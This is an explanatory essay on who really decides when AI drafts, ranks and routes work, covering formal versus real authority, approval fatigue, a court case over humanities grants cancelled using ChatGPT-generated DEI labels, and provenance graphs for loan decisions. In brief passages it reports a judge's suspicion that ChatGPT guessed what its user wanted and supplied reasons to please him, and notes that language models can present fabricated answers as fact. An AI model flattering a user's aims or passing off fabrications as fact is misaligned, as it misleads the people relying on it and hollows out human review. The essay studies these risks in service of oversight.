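# Who decides when AI drafts, ranks and routes: mapping decision rights and decision provenance in organizations

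## Formal authority, real authority and the record of a decision

A decision right is the recognized power to make a given kind of decision on an organization's behalf. Statutes, job descriptions and written delegations set out who in a hospital, bank or government agency may order a scan, grant a loan or cancel a contract. Mapping decision rights means finding out who holds them and whether those people actually make the decisions issued in their names.

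AI has made that last part harder. Software now drafts reports, ranks applicants and routes cases, and usually a person signs at the end. The signature identifies the approver but not the source of the content. To trace that source, an investigator needs decision provenance, the record of the data, systems, people and steps that produced the decision. This record matters most for consequential decisions, which seriously affect someone's money, liberty, health, work or rights, or the organization's direction. It is also relevant to the gradual disempowerment argument, the worry that people could lose control of institutions through many small handovers to AI.

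Economists worked out much of the vocabulary in the 1980s and 1990s, with human subordinates in mind.

### Decision rights and the steps of a decision

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it, so a manager whose choices nobody carries out does not have one. Their main concern is how to bring decision rights and relevant knowledge together, either by informing the person who holds the right or by giving the right to the person who knows. Informing people is harder than it seems because knowledge is transferred, in their usage, only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. Buying a physics book, for example, does not transfer the knowledge in it. Similarly, a manager who receives a fluent twelve-page summary from an AI system may not understand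 it well enough to act on it.

Different people can also have authority over different parts of a decision. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) distinguishes four steps. The table applies them to a clinic that needs forty new laptops, before and after it starts using an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction).

| Step | Meaning | Without AI | With an AI agent |
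|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals | An administrator collects quotes and writes the purchase order | The agent finds suppliers, recommends one and writes the order |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals to carry out | The head of finance approves | The head of finance approves |
| Implementation | Carrying out the approved proposal | The administrator places the order | The agent places the order |
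| Monitoring | Measuring performance and rewarding it | An accountant checks price, delivery and invoice | The accountant checks, perhaps from the agent's own report |

Fama and Jensen call initiating and implementing a decision "decision management", and ratifying and monitoring it "decision control". They argue that organizations separate the two when the people making the decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, so that someone else approves how they spend other people's money. Auditors apply the same logic when they recommend that the employee who bills customers should not also record the payments.

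Formally, the agent changes little. The approval chain (the ordered steps of review and sign-off between a proposal and its execution) still includes the head of finance. But she now sees only three of perhaps thirty suppliers, in an order the agent chose. Whoever or whatever selects the options has agenda-setting power over the person who chooses among them. If the accountant also relies on the agent's report, the head of finance's approval is almost all that still separates management from control.

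Control of one step can be enough to keep real authority over a decision. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows an operator who handed programming and much of the technical review to AI agents but kept control of what entered production. She did not reconstruct every coding choice, but she needed to know what each reviewing agent had observed and what its verdict could support. Adding a reviewer therefore moved part of the oversight work without removing it. This is a single, favourable case, in which the operator knew which step to control.

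### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how power over a decision depends on knowledge. Formal authority is the right to decide, as set out in law, statutes, job descriptions or delegations. Real authority is effective power over what is decided, whoever signs. Whether the clinic's head of finance has real authority over laptops depends on what she knows about them. Aghion and Tirole point to shareholders, who have limited control over their company's board, and to top executives, who may dominate the board but in turn rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

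In the model a superior and a subordinate face at least three possible projects that look alike at the start. Some are bad enough that neither party would pick blindly. Both investigate. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing; the subordinate does the same with probability e. A superior who knows the answer picks her own favourite. A superior who does not know it accepts whatever the subordinate proposes, because on average the proposal beats doing nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority when he knows and she does not:

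**probability that the subordinate has real authority = (1 − E) × e**

Suppose the head of finance learns enough to judge one order in five (E = 0.2) and the proposer learns enough to judge nine in ten (e = 0.9). The proposer then has real authority with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The head of finance decides in 0.20 of cases, and in the remaining 0.08 neither knows enough to judge the order, so the clinic buys nothing. If her workload grows and E drops to 0.05, the proposer's share rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, although nobody has amended a delegation.

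Those figures are for a fixed e. In the model e would rise too, since a subordinate who expects fewer reversals has more reason to do the research; at e = 0.95 his share would pass 0.90. The superior would then investigate less, because her gain from a little more investigation is proportional to 1 − αe, where α is the fraction of her best possible profit that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. With α at 0.9, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that factor from 0.55 to 0.19. It is therefore rational for her to check a good subordinate less. Urgency also reduces checking, since she has less reason to review a project carefully when there is less time to profit from it.

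Several of the assumptions are strong. Knowledge is all or nothing, and nobody can specify the right project in a contract beforehand. The subordinate has private goals, such as perks or a better career, and in the basic version he does not respond to money. The two parties' interests overlap at least partly, which is why rubber-stamping makes sense.

The uninformed superior must also either sign or refuse. Aghion and Tirole concede in a footnote that this restriction follows from the payoffs they chose. If she knew that one of the plausible projects would lose money, and could verify what the subordinate showed her, she could withhold approval until he had ruled that project out. This may be the most useful passage in the article for a busy approver, because she can demand evidence that rules out the bad laptops even if she knows very little about laptops.

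### An AI system in the subordinate's place

An AI agent that writes purchase orders fits the subordinate's role in the obvious respects. It does the searching, the superior can reverse it, and her attention is scarce. There is also reason to expect E to fall over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on decades of automation research to argue that long use of AI wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. Users who face one approval prompt after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. This is a position paper that relies partly on users' own reports, but it describes an old problem, which is that operators get less practice as their machines become more reliable.

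The model fits AI less well on motivation, because a human subordinate works harder when he expects to get his way. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, and observe that an AI system has no significant effort cost once built. An AI proposer's e would therefore stay the same however often people overruled it, and the figure of 0.855 needs no upward correction. Human effort does respond. Athey and colleagues put the AI on the superior's side and have a human employee do the searching, and the employee searches less as the AI improves. In one of their worked examples, where the AI makes the final decision, improving the AI leaves the organization worse off until the AI's chance of knowing the answer passes one half, if the employee's interests match the organization's.

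Another difference is that Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, if he has learned nothing, admits it and proposes nothing. A language model can present a fabricated answer as fact, as Mitchell and colleagues note, and the superior may not be able to tell from the text. Suppose the drafting system always proposes something and E is 0.05. The superior then passes 95 drafts in 100 without knowing whether they are right. If e is 0.9, the system also lacked the answer for between nine and ten of those 95.

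An employer can retrain a human subordinate or change what it rewards, but a customer cannot do the same with the values that a vendor has trained into a commercial model. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that prompts and local settings change a model's recommendations only within limits that the vendor set. Park compared versions of one open-weight model from before and after alignment training, in which a developer tunes a model toward chosen values. The later version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave legitimate reason to. The tests used stylized business dilemmas, and how much such limits constrain a laptop order is unknown. Still, a clinic may be sharing real authority with a vendor that its delegations do not mention.

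An organization's rules can shift real authority further even when the software stays the same. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces with identical AI recommendations. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and an employee who wants to override one must justify doing so. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three fields, found clinicians who kept the final decision, but also a setting where the system made the decision and staff had to explain it to customers.

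### Why a high approval rate proves little

Counting how often an approver refuses can understate the approver's real authority. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), for example, rules on government requests for surveillance. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that the court was approving over 99 percent of submissions each year, and critics called it a rubber stamp. But in a letter to members of Congress, FISC (2013) reported that between July and September 2013 its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of the matters submitted. The approval statistics also left out the applications that officials had withheld from final submission, often after hearing that a judge would probably refuse.

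The court was defending its own diligence, and a changed application is not necessarily a much narrower one. But the 99 percent approval rate could not have settled the argument either way, because a high rate is equally consistent with compliant judges and careful prosecutors. The rate for ordinary criminal wiretaps was even higher. Lawfare noted that judges refused five of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012.

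Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but add that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, since a subordinate who knows that a project would be rejected does not propose it. In that case the superior has real authority even though she overrules no one, because the proposals she would reject never reach her. Political scientists had faced the same problem in studying Congress, which seldom held hearings on its regulatory agencies. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran disputed the common view that the lack of hearings showed the agencies had escaped congressional control.

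An AI system can mechanically produce this sort of anticipation if developers train it on its reviewers' past approvals. A high approval rate may then mean that the system has learned the reviewer's standards. But if she approved past outputs without reading them, the system was trained on approvals that don't reflect her standards.

A superior can also hold back deliberately. Aghion and Tirole describe one who builds a reputation for intervening only on important matters, and they distinguish her from one who rubber-stamps. Some companies now recommend similar restraint in reviewing the actions of AI agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. So if the clinic's head of finance approves 98 percent of orders, she may be approving them unread,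 the agent may have learned what she likes, or she may have decided to intervene only on large orders.

Low approval rates are also hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers. Other evidence shows more clearly whether reviewers examine what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists the time an approver takes, the rate of edits and the quality of a sample of reviews. It also describes a direct test, in which materially wrong proposals are added to the queue but blocked from taking effect, to see whether the reviewer notices. Ten orders with an inflated price would quickly show whether a head of finance reads orders before approving them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic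 AI* (2026) adds a measure that takes less effort, which is to require reviewers to write down a reason when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree.

Even an attentive reviewer's approval is meaningful, according to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), only if the reviewer can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and either override the recommendation in practice or escalate it.

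### What to ask of a decision

Establishing who made a decision that involved AI requires knowing who was entitled to decide, who or what supplied the content, and what record shows this.

At the clinic, the written delegations show that the head of finance held the decision right. The content came from the agent, from the limits its vendor built in, and from whatever she changed before approving. A purchasing system that stores only her name, the time and the word "approved" proves that she ratified the order but gives an investigator no information about E. To reconstruct the rest, the investigator needs the agent's original draft, the suppliers it passed over, her edits, and the time between her opening the order and approving it. The clinic could keep these in an event log (a table of time-stamped steps showing what was done in each case and by whom or what) or in a provenance graph (a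 machine-readable diagram of how things, activities and responsible parties connect). If it kept neither, an auditor who asks a year later why the clinic chose that supplier will have only her signature and her recollection.

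## The cancelled humanities grants: a court works out who decided

In early April 2025 more than 1,400 scholars, libraries and other organizations learned by email that they had lost their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. The grants were worth over $100 million. Every notice carried the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman.

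Several scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and a group of grantees sued, and a federal court in New York had to establish whether McDonald had made the decision that went out under his name. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon concluded that two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had made it instead. DOGE was a White House body that President Trump created in January 2025 to cut spending. One of the two men had used ChatGPT to help build the list.

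### The chain that Congress set up

Congress created NEH in 1965 and gave the power to award grants to its chair, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The National Council on the Humanities, made up of the chair and 26 private citizens, must review applications. Its recommendations do not bind the chair, but he may not approve or reject an application before receiving one, unless the Council takes unreasonably long. For requests of $30,000 or less, the Council can delegate the decision to the chair, but it must still review what he does.

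In practice the approval chain is longer. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official who has served as acting chairman, testified that panels of peer reviewers first assess a proposal, then staff make a recommendation, then the Council reviews it, and then the chair acts. Chairs accepted the Council's recommendation more than 90 percent of the time because they trusted the peer review. So even in ordinary years the chair mostly followed the experts' judgment, though he could refuse.

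Congress wrote much less about taking a grant away. If a recipient "substantially fails" to meet the purposes of an award, the chair may count that against future applications, stop the recipient from using NEH's name, or require a disclaimer. A separate federal regulation lets an agency end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Wolfson could recall only a couple of terminations in roughly two decades at NEH, and those involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

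### From staff ratings to termination notices

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff responded by reviewing the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to those subjects, but did not cancel any as part of this review.

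Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, of DOGE's Small Agencies Team, first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before. Before the meeting, Fox had searched public grant descriptions for terms such as "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", which he called "Detection Codes", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later conceded under oath that these labels were subjective.

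The day after the meeting, Wolfson sent the two men the staff's spreadsheet, and Fox turned to the grants that staff had rated N/A. The American Council of Learned Societies counts 1,162 of them in *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). Fox entered each grant's short description into ChatGPT with a standard prompt that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and continued with instructions to start with yes or no, explain briefly, and stay under 120 characters. He did not define DEI. Neither he nor Cavanaugh opened the grant applications, so they and ChatGPT had only the spreadsheet's short descriptions to go on.

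Some of the answers were strange. A library wanted to digitize "flap books", old anatomy books with paper parts that readers lift, and ChatGPT linked the project to DEI because it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". ChatGPT also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry pressed cities to rewrite their building codes. That explanation is nearly 180 characters long, so either ChatGPT exceeded the limit or Fox ran more than one version of the prompt.

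Fox then merged the two sets of ratings. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, he entered a plain "yes" for every grant that staff had flagged, which erased the difference between "low" and "high". The merged list had 1,057 grants marked as DEI. Each had a "DEI Rationale", which was either a note that NEH had identified the connection or ChatGPT's explanation, copied word for word.

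That left about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. Fox and Cavanaugh reviewed these as well and presumed them wasteful unless they fitted the administration's aims. Fox had asked McDonald and Wolfson to mark any N/A grants that did not seem to conflict with the administration's priorities, and DOGE would cancel the rest. The two NEH officials could recommend sparing a grant only if it concerned the American Revolution or if its loss "would not reflect well" on the administration, and never if it related to DEI. About 40 grants survived, many of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

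Fox had drafted the notices with a DOGE lawyer, and he sent most of them on 2 April from a Microsoft email account outside NEH's official system. The notices said NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda". They did not include the rationales from the spreadsheet, so grantees could not have learned from them that ChatGPT had played any part.

### The evidence about who decided

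The government maintained throughout the case that McDonald was the final decision-maker, and some evidence supported this. His name was on the notices, and Trump's order of 26 February had made each agency head responsible for reviewing and ending grants, "in consultation with" a DOGE team lead. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "ended up recommending" the final list to McDonald and Wolfson. McDonald himself testified that he "was the final decider".

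Emails from late March and early April suggest the opposite. On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top on this" and that "we'd prefer that you remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald.

McDonald objected the next day. He called the projects that staff had rated N/A "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and he urged Fox to spare any grant whose stated rationale showed no DEI component. But in the same email he wrote, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation.

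This exchange is probably the best evidence in the case. McDonald and the DOGE officials disagreed in writing about a large group of grants, and the grants ended anyway. When lawyers showed Wolfson the "it's your decision" line, he accepted that it was "hard to reconcile" with the claim that McDonald made the final decision.

The signature is weaker evidence than it appears. Fox typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the foot of the notices with McDonald's permission, and assistants often sign for their superiors this way. The signature counts against the government mainly because Fox also chose the grants, wrote the text and sent the emails.

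McDonald also did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and he testified that he did not consider it a suitable tool for the job. Questioned about entries on the list, he said that several of the rationales made no sense and that the one for the flap books "mischaracterizes the grant". Not knowing the method does not prove that he had no say, since NEH's chairs had long accepted recommendations without repeating the peer review. It was more damaging that he could not explain the results. For example, he did not know why DOGE had kept a grant to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia while cancelling others.

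Other NEH officials believed DOGE had made the decision. The chief information officer told one grantee that "DOGE did indeed cancel your award" and that staff like himself had not realized it was happening. The head of the research division wrote that the cancellation of several fellowships "was not an agency decision". Both officials were reporting their impressions, though neither had an obvious reason to make them up.

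McMahon concluded that McDonald had made only one decision, to let his name appear on the letters, and she called the name a "fig leaf". To conclude this, she had to set aside his sworn statement that he was the decider. That is a strong step at summary judgment, where a judge rules without a trial and must read the evidence in favour of the side she rules against. She relied on an exception for self-serving testimony that the rest of the record thoroughly contradicts. McDonald had kept his formal authority but no longer controlled the decisions. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because he objected to cancelling grants he did know about and his objections made no difference.

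### Twenty-seven documents, then 3,700

Most of these facts came out because a judge ordered the government to release them. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies act and how courts review them, requires a judge to examine the "whole record" of a decision. Courts take this to mean everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The agency must also defend its action on the grounds it gave at the time and may not substitute better ones later. Normally the agency assembles the record itself, so the court depends on the agency's judgment about who the decision-makers were and what they looked at.

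The government filed its record in September 2025. McMahon counted 27 documents, all from NEH. None covered the criteria for choosing grants, who had applied them, or keyword searches and AI. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, puts the number at 23 and reports that on 18 December the judge found the record incomplete and ruled that it should also include material from DOGE and other agencies. The missing material included a spreadsheet that officials in different agencies could edit and that had been the central tool of the review.

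In January 2026 the government produced about 3,700 more documents. It withheld another 96 as privileged, but the judge ordered it to release those too. The plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. Some of what they learned would not have appeared in any log, such as McDonald's ignorance of ChatGPT and Cavanaugh's admission that the pressure from above was made up.

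The new evidence changed the outcome on whether DOGE had acted beyond its powers. In July 2025, before any of it had emerged, McMahon ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to succeed on that claim. In May 2026 she gave them judgment on it without a trial. She also found that the government had misrepresented the first record as complete and had not made a good-faith search.

Using a lawsuit to find out who decided has obvious drawbacks. This one took a year, required plaintiffs with lawyers, and covered a single episode at one small agency. It could also uncover only what people had kept. Fox happened to have saved ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet, and on 3 April he emailed his keyword list from one of his work accounts to another. If he had read the answers on screen and recorded only "yes" or "no", the lawyers might have had little more than his memory to work with.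 A duty to keep AI drafts is meant to preserve this kind of evidence.

McMahon did not decide the Administrative Procedure Act claims. Emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had left it unclear whether ordinary federal courts can hear such claims when grant money is at stake, and she chose to wait for a full ruling. The plaintiffs used the evidence to win on other grounds.

### Why DOGE had no power to decide

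Once the court found that DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel, the argument about its powers was fairly simple. A government body has only the powers that Congress or the Constitution gives it. Congress gave the power over NEH's grants to the chair and gave DOGE none, so DOGE's choice was *ultra vires* (beyond its powers) and had no legal effect.

The government cited the president's orders, but those orders told DOGE's teams to advise agency heads and left the decisions to them. In a separate case about whether DOGE must release documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". That position helped the government resist disclosure, but it left DOGE with no power of its own to cite once the emails showed DOGE overruling an agency head.

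A broader presidential order could not have supplied the missing power either. McMahon relied here on the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Truman believed a strike would endanger the country's defence, but no statute allowed the seizure, and the Court held that he could not authorize it himself.

The court concedes that the rules on consulting the Council cover awarding grants, not terminating them. It also leaves open how far a chair acting on his own judgment could use the federal regulation to cancel grants that no longer suit an agency's priorities. The holding on authority therefore depends heavily on the finding about who decided. If McDonald had chosen the grants to cancel himself, the plaintiffs would have needed a different argument.

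### What ChatGPT settled and what the officials settled

McMahon also held that the terminations violated the First Amendment, because they penalized grantees for viewpoints that the government associated with DEI, and that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Neither holding depends on which official decided. The government argued against the First Amendment claim that any sorting by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT, not by the government.

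McMahon rejected the argument and ruled for the grantees. She treated the classifications as the government's, writing that "the Government, using ChatGPT" had classified one project after another as DEI. She had good reason. Fox wrote the question, and its words "relate at all" meant that even a slight connection to DEI could count. He did not define DEI, and he copied the answers into the list and acted on them. He later stood by some of them. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, he testified that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an 1873 attack on Black citizens in Louisiana, properly counted as DEI because it focused on a specific race.

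The plaintiffs' figures allow a rough estimate of how much ChatGPT contributed to the outcome. They give totals without a full breakdown, so the table assumes that the 400 or so unflagged grants were the ones for which ChatGPT answered no.

| Group of grants | Rough number | Why they were on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rating of low, medium or high | 300 | Fox treated every staff flag as a yes | Cancelled |
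| Staff rating of N/A, ChatGPT answered yes | 760 | ChatGPT's answer to Fox's question | Cancelled |
| Staff rating of N/A, ChatGPT answered no | 400 | Fox and Cavanaugh presumed them wasteful | All but about 40 cancelled |

These numbers are approximate, and their sum is slightly lower than the ruling's count of 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists. They also depend on DOGE having followed its rule against sparing anything related to DEI. But it is clear enough that ChatGPT's answers made little difference to whether a grant survived. Grants that got a yes were cancelled, and so were about nine in ten of those that got a no.

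They did affect the reasons. ChatGPT determined which of the N/A grants were labeled DEI, and McDonald's limited right to ask for exceptions did not cover grants with that label. ChatGPT also wrote a rationale for each of some 760 cancellations, and no person had to compose or defend those rationales at the time. Because a spreadsheet with a reason in every row looks like the product of a review, McDonald may have found it harder to see how little reviewing anyone had done.

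Fox and Cavanaugh decided nearly everything else, some of it before anyone used ChatGPT. On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years, with about $322 million unspent that could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald understood the aim as a "clean slate". Fox and Cavanaugh then chose the question for ChatGPT, decided what a yes would mean, made cancellation the default for the remaining grants, and rejected McDonald's objections.

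McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is possible, but the ruling cites no test of it. If the table is about right, ChatGPT answered no for roughly a third of the grants that Fox entered, so it was not agreeing every time. The undefined term and the low threshold in the prompt could explain many of the odd results by themselves.

### The appeal

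McMahon barred the government from enforcing the terminations, ordered it to rescind them, and prohibited it from giving the money to anyone else. The government appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026. On 5 August the judge ordered 2.5 percent of the grant money held back in case the plaintiffs' lawyers later win a share of it as fees. They had asked for 15 percent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in late August.

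The plaintiffs have also appealed to the same court. The American Council of Learned Societies explains in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* that their appeal concerns the closing of NEH offices and the elimination of programs, which the May ruling did not cover. In the government's appeal, a finding that McDonald made the decision would undercut the holding on DOGE's authority. The two constitutional holdings could still stand, because the First and Fifth Amendments bind an agency's chair as much as DOGE.

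## A credit decision recorded as a provenance graph

In the humanities case, it took a lawsuit to establish who had decided, because nobody had set out to record it. Software can record each step of a decision as it happens, in a form other programs can search. Researchers at King's College London and the University of Southampton built such a record for loan decisions in a three-month study with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The study led to a longer project, PLEAD, which piloted the method on credit applications and school places (University of Southampton, *PLEAD*, 2021).

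The study's fictitious lender uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability of "charge-off", meaning that the borrower is unlikely to repay. The system automatically refuses loans when this probability is above 50 percent and approves them when it is 20 percent or less. A loan officer decides the cases in between. To keep the demonstration simple, the researchers simulated the officer with software.

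Application 48 came from a plant operator in Arizona who earned $90,000 a year and wanted to borrow $35,000 over five years to consolidate debts. The model estimated a 35.4 percent probability of charge-off and recommended approval. Because that figure fell between the two limits, the application went to officer 112, who refused it. Formally, this is an override, a human decision that departs from an AI system's recommendation.

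### The parts of the graph

The researchers used PROV, a vocabulary for provenance published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types:

- An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing, such as an application form or a decision.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities.
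- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. It can be a person, an organization or a running program.

Relations connect the entities, activities and agents. Their names are in the past tense because PROV describes what happened, not what should have happened. The table shows a simplified graph of application 48. FICO is an American company that sells credit scores.

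| Relation | Meaning | In application 48 |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity made use of an entity | The officer's review used the application, the credit file, the FICO score and the model's recommendation |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced the entity | The model's classification produced the recommendation; the review produced the refusal |
| wasDerivedFrom | Another entity shaped this one | The recommendation came from the application, credit file and FICO score; the refusal came from those three and the recommendation |
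| wasAttributedTo | An agent is answerable for the entity | The credit file leads to a credit agency, the score to FICO, the refusal to officer 112 |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in the activity | The classification leads to a computer, the review to officer 112 |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another | The computer and officer 112 both acted for the lender |

### Two queries

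To find out what the refusal depended on, an investigator can run a program that starts at the refusal and follows every wasDerivedFrom link backwards until none is left. It reaches the application, the credit file, the FICO score and the recommendation, then reaches the first three again through the recommendation. The FICO score could therefore have affected the refusal both through the officer's own reading of it and through the model. The graph does not show how much either route contributed.

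Even the links need some caution. W3C warns that what an activity produces does not necessarily derive from what it used. For example, a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Someone has to decide when a wasDerivedFrom link is justified, and PROV does not specify how. In the loan system, where software took the officer's role, the programmers must have decided this in advance.

The investigator may also ask on whose behalf each step took place. To find out, the program follows the link from each activity to its agent, and then any actedOnBehalfOf link from that agent. The computer that classified the application and officer 112, who reviewed it, both acted on the lender's behalf. Under W3C's definition, an agent that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome, so the lender cannot disclaim the refusal by attributing it to the computer or the officer.

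No such link connects FICO or the credit agency to the lender. The graph attributes the score to FICO but does not record how FICO calculated it. The investigator would need FICO's own records to trace the score further back.

### From the graph to an explanation

In workshops with the regulator's experts, the researchers identified 13 kinds of question that an applicant or the lender might ask. For example, an applicant might want to know where the lender got their data, and the lender might ask who selected the data for the model. Few applicants would want to read a graph, so the researchers wrote templates that turn query results into sentences.

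The system could answer eight of the 13. The researchers left out three kinds of question about fairness and bias because those terms had no agreed definitions. Two others, about the lender's procedures and its continuing checks on the model, needed records of human work outside the software. One unanswered question was how the lender had chosen its limits of 20 and 50 percent. Whoever chose them decided which applicants would reach an officer, and probably had more real authority over the lender's loans than officer 112 did.

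Huynh and colleagues showed that a computer can generate such explanations quickly, but they did not test whether applicants understood them. The model remained a black box, so the graph shows which data went into it but not which items affected the decision.

### Did the officer think about the score?

One of the eight questions is whether the decision was fully automated. In the researchers' sample answer, the system outputs "No", notes that a credit officer reviewed the recommendation, and lists the documents behind the officer's decision. The system uses labels in the graph, such as "HumanLedActivity", to produce this answer.

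Two later graphs on Open Provenance, the demonstration's website, show how little those labels can mean. Application 700 had a charge-off probability of 21.1 percent, just above the limit for automatic approval. Its graph records a "HumanDecision" by officer 112 to approve the loan. According to the timestamps, the whole process took about four milliseconds. Application 571, at 17.3 percent, received automatic approval in a process that took about 3.6 milliseconds, and Open Provenance lists no officer for it.

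The researchers said openly that they had simulated the officer, but a real bank could produce the same graph if its software recorded a human review whenever an employee clicked "approve". The only sign of the simulation is that the timestamps cover the model's classification and the process as a whole, while the officer's review has no start or end time of its own.

A lender could add those times, the pages the officer opened and a written reason. This would help, although an officer may keep a file open for five minutes while talking on the phone. Planted errors, like the overpriced orders suggested for the clinic, would test more directly whether officers check the files.

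The officer rejected the model's advice and refused application 48, but the graph does not record a reason. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgment than it may appear. A simulator supplied the judgment in this example, and even a human officer might have followed a simple rule, such as refusing anyone above 35 percent. An investigator needs event logs from many cases to find out whether an officer nearly always agrees with the model.

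Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine whether a person's involvement was meaningful, or whether a computer could determine it at all. Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, the team's legal scholar, told King's College London that generated explanations should support human intervention, not replace it.

### When the score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The researchers designed their question about automation to help establish whether this rule applied. On a simple reading, an officer's presence in the graph would show that the rule did not apply.

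In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made it unsafe to rely on that reading, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

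The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise both companies might avoid having to explain the result, because SCHUFA could say the lender had decided, and the lender could say it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had observed that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

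In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court considered real as well as formal authority. The lender held the decision right, but the agency's calculation could still count as the decision. The test is hard to apply because the Court did not say how heavily the lender must rely on the calculation. In a PROV graph, the "used" link between the review and the FICO score looks the same whether the officer glanced at the score or followed it blindly. An organization can add details to the link in PROV, such as a weight, but someone would have to supply a truthful figure.

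A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she might not understand it.

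A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

Provenance records are useful for this kind of explanation. The graph for application 48 identifies the model version and the data that went into the model, so the lender could run it again with a higher income or a smaller loan and report how the result changed. The lender could not test the officer's decision this way. Since the model had recommended approval, the applicant would need the officer's reasons, which the graph lacks.

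These rulings apply in the EU and do not bind courts in the UK, where the researchers carried out their study.

### Records that cover more than one company and one decision

The SCHUFA case also shows a practical limit of a single lender's graph. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) had already argued that investigators lose track of data when it moves between organizations. They proposed recording the whole chain of systems behind a decision, from its inputs to its later effects, and the companies responsible for each part. For application 48, the chain would extend back into FICO's systems. It would also extend forward if, for example, the application left a mark on the credit file and another lender's model later used it.

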